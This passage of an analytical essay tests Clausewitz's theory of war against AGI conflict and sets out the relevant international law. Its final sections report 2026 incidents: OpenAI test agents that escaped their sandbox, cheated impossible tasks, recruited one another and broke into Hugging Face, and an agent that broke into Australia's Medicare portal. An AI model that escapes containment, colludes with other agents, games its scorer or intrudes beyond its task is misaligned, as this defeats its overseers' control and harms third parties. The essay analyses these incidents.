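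But even things that consist entirely of human activity can exist before anyone recognises them. A country can be in a recession for months before its economists notice. The reply is also a problem for Zweibelson's own idea, because if war existed only where humans believed in it, there could be no phantasmal wars that no human noticed. He could say that the AGIs would maintain the idea of war among themselves. Then war would no longer depend on human belief, and we could ask whether the AGIs' conflict involved force, a purpose and resistance, as we would for any other conflict.

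The two AGIs in his opening story seem to meet that test, since each uses force against an opponent that can do the same. Their conflict is also a disaster for the people around them, who might never learn its cause.

Ignorance of a conflict matters more when the people who cannot see it are supposed to be one of the belligerents. In the Taiwan story, most people stop wanting to resist and do not know why. Clausewitz held that war begins with the defender, so his theory clearly implies that if nobody defended Taiwan, China would have achieved a political purpose without a war.

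Zweibelson could fairly object that a theory centred on fighting would lead a government to watch for an invasion while it lost the country to an enemy working through its telephones. This objection to the theory's usefulness is stronger than the claim that the theory could not be true. A general who cannot detect an enemy cannot work out what it wants or what it would settle for. But if the enemy really is undetectable, a different theory would not help him.

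### Whether a replacement could do better

Techno-eschatology is also a human theory, so if human theories cannot apply to a conflict that humans cannot grasp, it cannot apply either.

Zweibelson nevertheless says a good deal about what AGIs would do. For example, he expects one that arose in a Berkeley laboratory to try to eliminate a rival about to appear in Beijing, because a superintelligence would not want competition. Any student of politics could follow that reasoning. If we can understand something about these conflicts, we can compare theories about them, and if we understand nothing, we have no grounds for saying that they would be final.

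Compagnoni uses similar reasoning against writers who treat the singularity as the end of the world. He argues that if we cannot know what the new reality will be like, we cannot conclude either that it will destroy us or that it will save us. But he is not entirely consistent, because he also suggests that people's inability to understand a superintelligence's aims and methods would undermine the definition of war.

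A modest version of Zweibelson's proposal survives this objection. We can know that our knowledge has limits without knowing what lies beyond them, so he could warn governments that their theories may at some point stop working. That is sensible advice, but it is not a new philosophy of war and gives no reason to expect a final battle.

Techno-eschatology is also more a theory of when wars will end than of how anyone fights them. It could be dangerous in practice, because a government that believed the loser of the AGI race would never recover might attack before a rival finished its AGI. Zweibelson recognises this, and says AGI may be the only emerging threat that some societies would think justified a nuclear first strike. His own recommendations are much more conventional: better security at AI laboratories, export controls on chips, and a lead over China of a year or two. Clausewitz would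 have understood these as means that a state uses to achieve a political purpose.

Rapoport described another philosophy, the cataclysmic, that might suit the people in the opening story better. It treats war as something that befalls humanity, like a fire or an epidemic. Survivors of the collapse would need food, shelter and some way of preventing another such disaster, and they would have no final battle to fight.

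### "On AGI-War"

Strategists of the nuclear age also argued over whether to replace Clausewitz. According to Zweibelson, Rapoport thought nuclear weapons had made Clausewitz's logic obsolete, because nobody could win a war that destroyed everyone. Bernard Brodie disagreed in an essay for the 1976 Princeton edition of *On War*, where he treated Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* as a useful supplement to Clausewitz. Compagnoni's proposed "On AGI-War" follows that model.

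Kahn's 1960 book shows how later work can supplement Clausewitz. One of its tables paired numbers of American dead, from 2 million to 160 million, with estimates of how long the economy would take to recover, from one year to a hundred. Clausewitz could not have supplied such figures, but they mattered because a government that knew what a war might do to the country could ask his question of whether any political purpose was worth it.

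An "On AGI-War" might similarly explain how to disarm an enemy that keeps hidden copies of itself, how far to trust a promise written into software, and what peace would mean between two systems that could merge. Readers would still need to ask what each side wanted and how much it would risk.

However, Kahn was writing about a new weapon in the hands of familiar belligerents, whereas an AGI might be a new kind of belligerent with its own aims. If conflict between AGIs has a distinct nature, as Compagnoni suspects, a book about it would start a new subject rather than supplement Clausewitz. His proposal fits best for human wars in which an AGI takes part.

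### Claims that name no species

The case for keeping Clausewitz is strongest for his most general claims: belligerents use force to achieve something, they act against opponents who react, and they cannot be sure what will happen. Each claim follows from features that an AI belligerent could have. Any system that fights for a goal is using force as an instrument. If its enemy also plans, each must allow for what the other will do, and neither can predict the result with certainty.

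Zweibelson's opening story illustrates all three. The American AGI wants control of the country's defences, which it says it needs to stop a Chinese attack. The Chinese AGI treats this as a threat and strikes first. Presumably neither meant to be destroyed, so at least one of them miscalculated.

Clausewitz's theory can also explain why this war is so extreme. Everything happens within hours and there is no second round, so the war lacks most of the things that he thought keep real wars limited. Zweibelson wrote the story to show that we need a new theory, but the war in it closely resembles the one that Clausewitz described in pure theory and did not expect to see.

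Zweibelson complains more broadly that Western armies treat war as if it obeyed Newton's laws, with fixed principles and predictable effects. Many military manuals may deserve this criticism, but it fits Clausewitz poorly. He attacked the theorists who reduced war to geometry, and Zweibelson acknowledges that Clausewitz was much less mechanical than his contemporary Jomini, who looked for general rules of victory. In a note probably written in 1830, which Zweibelson quotes in an endnote, Clausewitz said a scientific theory of war would be very hard to construct because war involves "matters that no permanent law can provide for".

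### The price of a thin theory

This defence leaves a theory that is almost certain to be true of any war between AI systems but predicts very little about one, because it claims only that belligerents have purposes, react to each other and face uncertainty. If two AGIs compared their strengths and settled without fighting, a defender of Clausewitz could say that each had served its purpose. If they fought until both were destroyed, he could say that each had reacted to the other and misjudged the outcome. Because the theory fits both results, it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Milevski's looser idea of politics, which kept Clausewitz's theory applicable to militias, has a similar drawback.

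Clausewitz himself claimed much more than this. In Book VII of *On War*, for example, he argued that an attacking army usually grows weaker as it advances, because it has to besiege fortresses, guard a lengthening supply line and leave troops in the places it has taken. Eventually it passes what he called the culminating point, after which the defender can strike back with superior force.

Clausewitz's claim that an attacker weakens as it advances may not hold for an AI that captures data centres. Each one could run more copies of the system, and those copies could help to capture the next, so the attacker might grow stronger with every success. But it would also need electricity, cooling and spare parts at every site, and perhaps people willing to provide them. Either way, we could test Clausewitz's claim by checking whether the attacker weakens as it captures more sites, whereas the bare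 statement that force serves a purpose gives us nothing to test.

Clausewitz also offered two reasons why armies spend so much of a war standing still. He argued that defence is stronger than attack, so both sides may be too weak to attack at the same time, and that each side knows little about the other's situation. An AI might pause for the same reasons. But if it could find flaws in its enemy's software much faster than the enemy could repair them, attack might become stronger than defence, and the pauses that give people a chance to negotiate might disappear.

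Defenders of a thin Clausewitz can reply that he never meant his theory to predict the course of a war. In Book II he says theory should educate the future commander's mind, or guide him in educating himself, but should not accompany him to the battlefield. Asking what an enemy wants and how it will react is useful training even if the theory cannot answer those questions. This is a good reason to read *On War*, but a government facing an AI would still have to find the answers elsewhere. The bargaining model gives more definite answers about when a deal is possible, partly because it leaves out passion and friction.

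### What a rival would have to explain

Einstein's theory of gravity shows how a replacement can succeed. Nineteenth-century astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's laws predicted. Einstein's theory accounted for the difference and gave nearly the same results as Newton's for most everyday purposes. Supporters of techno-eschatology don't yet have a comparable observation that Clausewitz's theory fails to explain. They rely on imagined wars, and in the most detailed one the AGIs behave much as Clausewitz would have expected.

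A rival theory would have to predict something about conflicts with AI that Clausewitz's theory gets wrong or leaves open. It might explain why some AI systems keep a conflict limited while others do not, or when an attacker gains strength by advancing. It would also have to explain human wars at least as well as his does, or its proponents would have to explain clearly why those wars are a separate subject. Compagnoni quotes Antulio Echevarria's 2003 judgement that Clausewitz's framework suited the wars of a globalised world better than any alternative. Echevarria was right to compare the framework with its alternatives, and a better alternative could change that conclusion.

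Phantasmal war may be the most promising place to start, if its supporters stop calling it incomprehensible. A government needs a way to tell an attack on its people's beliefs from an ordinary change of mind. In the Taiwan story, the people who still want to resist are those whom certain social media did not reach. Investigators could look for a pattern like that and check whether it appeared suddenly and whether the same messages had reached everyone who changed their mind. *On War* offers little help with this, because Clausewitz assumed that a people under attack would know it.

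## What the law says, and how the AI attacks of 2026 were classed

A government under attack from an AI must decide whether the conflict is a war before theorists agree, because its legal powers depend on the answer. Suppose the system in case 3 is running in a data centre where forty technicians work. In an armed conflict, an air force may bomb the data centre if the building contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. In peacetime, a government that knowingly killed the technicians would almost certainly break the law. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because the state would have been killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground.

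The label can also affect who pays. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, badly disrupted the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay because their policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. Lloyd's of London has since told its insurers to exclude some losses from state-backed cyberattacks, but that exclusion probably wouldn't apply to an attack by an AI without state backing.

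### Who can be a party to an armed conflict

Lawyers now mostly ask whether an "armed conflict" exists, whatever the two sides call it. The usual test comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians, who argued that there was no armed conflict in his district at the time. In October 1995 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected that argument. It held that an armed conflict exists whenever states use armed force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups" or between such groups within a state.

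Political purpose is not part of the test. In *Limaj* (2005), defence lawyers argued that Serbian forces in Kosovo had been trying to drive out a population, not to defeat an enemy army. The judges replied that the purpose of the violence was irrelevant. The law therefore does not require the element Clausewitz thought most important, so nobody would have to prove in court that an AI had a policy.

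An AI with no state behind it would have to qualify as an organised armed group. In *Haradinaj* (2008), the tribunal listed signs of organisation that earlier judgments had relied on, including a command structure with disciplinary rules, a headquarters, control of territory, access to weapons and recruits, the ability to plan operations, and the ability to speak with one voice and conclude a ceasefire. No single sign is essential. The system in case 3 has no territory in the ordinary sense, but it can plan, coordinate its copies and offer terms at least as well as most rebel armies.

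It is harder to say whether a "group" can consist of software. The law of armed conflict gives every party duties, such as treating prisoners humanely. A court can try a rebel commander who ignores these duties, but it cannot imprison a program. But the law already binds rebels who never agreed to it, because it exists largely to protect people caught up in the fighting, and a court could recognise a conflict with an AI for the same reason. Doing so might leave people less safe, because peacetime law already protects the technicians in the data centre better than the law of armed conflict would. Recognising a conflict would mainly give governments more freedom to kill them.

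The violence must also be intense enough. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the view that stealing or deleting data would not create an armed conflict between a state and a group, even on a large scale. Two AI systems that only erased each other's files, as they might in case 4, would therefore not be in an armed conflict. Blackouts that killed people for weeks come closer to the required intensity.

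A state does not cease to exist when its government collapses. Somalia, for example, remained a member of the United Nations after 1991 despite having no working central government. The two automated networks in Case 2 could therefore still be fighting an armed conflict between states, even though nobody is left who could sign a peace treaty.

### Self-defence when no state is responsible

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their scale and effects matter. A blackout would probably have to kill many people to qualify.

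Article 51 does not say who the attacker must be. In a 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the Court described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state. But the Security Council had affirmed the right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the United States later bombed Islamic State in Syria, arguing that the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group. If the American view is right, a government could presumably also defend itself against an AI that no state directed, though these precedents all involve human attackers.

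An armed attack may also require some intention. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the Court rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran partly because nobody had shown that the missile and mines were meant for American ships in particular. The system in case 3 might meet this requirement, because it chooses which governments to pressure. The chemical works in case 5 has no target, so on this reasoning its poison would not be an armed attack however many people it killed.

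Even if a government has a right to defend itself against an AI, copies of that AI may be running in a country that has attacked nobody. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for private actors who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. Nobody directs the system in case 3, but the country hosting it may still be at fault, as Albania was in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after two British destroyers hit mines in its waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. It also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by later sweeping the mines without permission. By analogy, a government that learns that an attacking AI is running on its territory has to act, but if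 it fails to, the victims are not automatically entitled to send in troops.

Governments sometimes use bombs in disaster response too. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off its oil. The International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity, a plea that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act when nothing else would avert a grave and imminent peril. A government might use the same plea to excuse destroying an abandoned server farm at sea. But the plea fails if the act seriously damages another state's essential interests, as bombing a busy data centre in that state's capital surely would.

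Criminal law is the usual remedy for harm that no state directed. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, though, and courts do not put software on trial. Prosecutors would have to find a person or company that intended the harm or recklessly allowed it, and in case 3 there may be none.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI called in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about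 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. In Clausewitz's terms, OpenAI had supplied the purpose, which was to pass the test, and the agents chose the aim. They chose badly, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

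The agents' purpose may also have changed. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect information and access that might be useful to the group. Some even risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help the others. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" who looked for agents with little left to lose and pressed them to volunteer. This is relevant to whether identical copies could form a political community, because many agents accepted sacrifices for a group that was only a few days old, even though they had separate tasks and could have behaved as rivals or strangers.

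By the list in *Haradinaj*, the agents were partly organised. One coordinator handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed work on to others. They had rules for telling each other to wait or stop, but discipline was patchy, and one agent complained that another had ignored requests to pause. No agent could have negotiated for all of them, and each would disappear when its test run ended. The attack dwindled on 12 July largely because many of the runs, including those of its main coordinators, had ended.

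Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because the attack went beyond its instructions, but went ahead after another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues say the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds but were inclined to help their peers.

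The attack lacks two parts of Clausewitz's definition of war, one of which is violence. The agents copied data and took control of servers, but neither report describes any injury or physical damage, so the attack fails Rid's test and even Stone's looser one.

The agents also did not try to compel anyone. They were looking for information that Hugging Face might hold. On 10 July some of them requested access to private datasets, and the next day they began to break in. In one exchange that OpenAI quotes, an agent proposed sending a polite email asking a dataset's owner for access. Another agent told it not to, saying that this would be manipulating a person outside the test. Neither the requests nor the proposed email included a threat of harm for refusing.

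Hugging Face did resist, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but it did not know who was attacking it. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July. If the victim had been a suspicious state with an army, it could have blamed a foreign government during those days.

Hostile intention is the hardest element to judge. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the agents' recorded reasoning, in which they treat Hugging Face as a place to search. The record is imperfect, because Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable to read over a thousand long transcripts, and could not question the main model involved. Still, an intention to harm Hugging Face would probably have shown up in so much material.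 The agents' actions look most like espionage, which Rid considers distinct from war.

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* treats the attack as an accident rather than an operation that somebody ordered. This fairly describes OpenAI's part, since the company had tried to confine its agents. It fits the agents less well, because they discussed whether to go ahead and then did so. OpenAI prefers to call the incident a "warning shot", although that term normally implies that someone intended to give a warning.

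### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had already broken into a government website in June, though almost nobody knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

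OpenAI had identified the breach by 12 August, during a review of its agents' past behaviour. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for the public to report security flaws. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

This time the victim was a state, so Article 51 could have been relevant, but the effects were far too slight for an armed attack. There was even less sign of a war than at Hugging Face, since a lone agent had been looking for statistics. Australia's ANZUS treaty with the United States and New Zealand also concerns armed attacks, and its drafters presumably did not foresee an intrusion by an American company's agent.

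In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes that if the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese organisation, Australia would have assumed that an adversary had made a deliberate political choice. Agents like this one can commit hostile acts that no human decided on. Clausewitz would have said that an act without hostile intention was not hostile, but a government that finds an intruder in its network sees only the act. Australia had weeks to investigate, but in a crisis its leaders might have only minutes.

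Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) warn in *When AI Agents Attack* that attribution will become harder as one person or organisation runs thousands of agents that outsiders cannot easily tell from human users. Attribution remains possible when somebody is directing the agents. In 2025 Anthropic attributed a hacking campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, even though Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, had carried out 80–90% of the work. That campaign belongs with case 1, because people chose the objective. The Medicare agent had been assigned a research question about health spending, so investigators who traced it to its owner would have found no plan of attack.

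### What governments called it

Australian ministers treated the breach as a serious security failure. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it on 24 September, he called it "obviously unacceptable" and said the agent had not taken no for an answer, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, described the impact as "relatively minor". The government set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. In a later press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), Albanese said that a "rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites". No official quoted in these reports called the breach an armed attack or an act of war.

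OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and had wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, as TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports. He also said new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of a further breach within 48 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

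On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it did not publish the review itself. It plans an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, one recommendation is to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this offence if it developed an AI model that does harm and failed to take reasonable steps to stop the harm.

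Such an offence would avoid the problem of the guilty mind, because prosecutors would not have to show that any human or machine had meant to do harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent the bribery of foreign officials, but in those cases a person still pays the bribe. Nobody has yet brought a case against OpenAI under existing law. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. The new offence would be of little use in case 3 if the attacking system had outlived the company that built it, or no longer depended on anyone a court could fine.

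American government websites suffered similar intrusions, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for global AI standards and human control, while President Trump, in his speech at the United Nations, attacked calls for a slowdown.

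Trump had already created another way to respond to attackers without state backing. Just Security reports that a 2026 presidential memorandum sets up a programme that lets private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. A group counts as a target unless intelligence shows that it is connected to a foreign government. The memorandum bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. It does not bar operations by AI agents, so if officials decided that a foreign swarm of AI agents was a "group", an American company could send its own agents to disable it, and the government would treat the fight as action against crime.
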